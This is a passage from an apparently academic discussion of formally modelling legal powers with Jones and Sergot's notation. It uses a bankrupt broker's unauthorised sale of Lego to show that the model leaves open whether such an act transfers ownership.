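The model also leaves open whether an unauthorised act takes legal effect. If the bankrupt broker sells the Lego anyway, the rules respond as they would to any other sale, and his duty to sell ends. The model shows that no power covered the sale, but not whether the buyer now owns the Lego. Real legal systems give effect to some unauthorised acts and not others. For example, a forged deed normally transfers nothing, but a thief's sale is sometimes valid. Adding a rule about which sales count as transfers would settle who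 owns the Lego. Jones and Sergot's notation can express such a rule, but the modeller would have to find it in the law.
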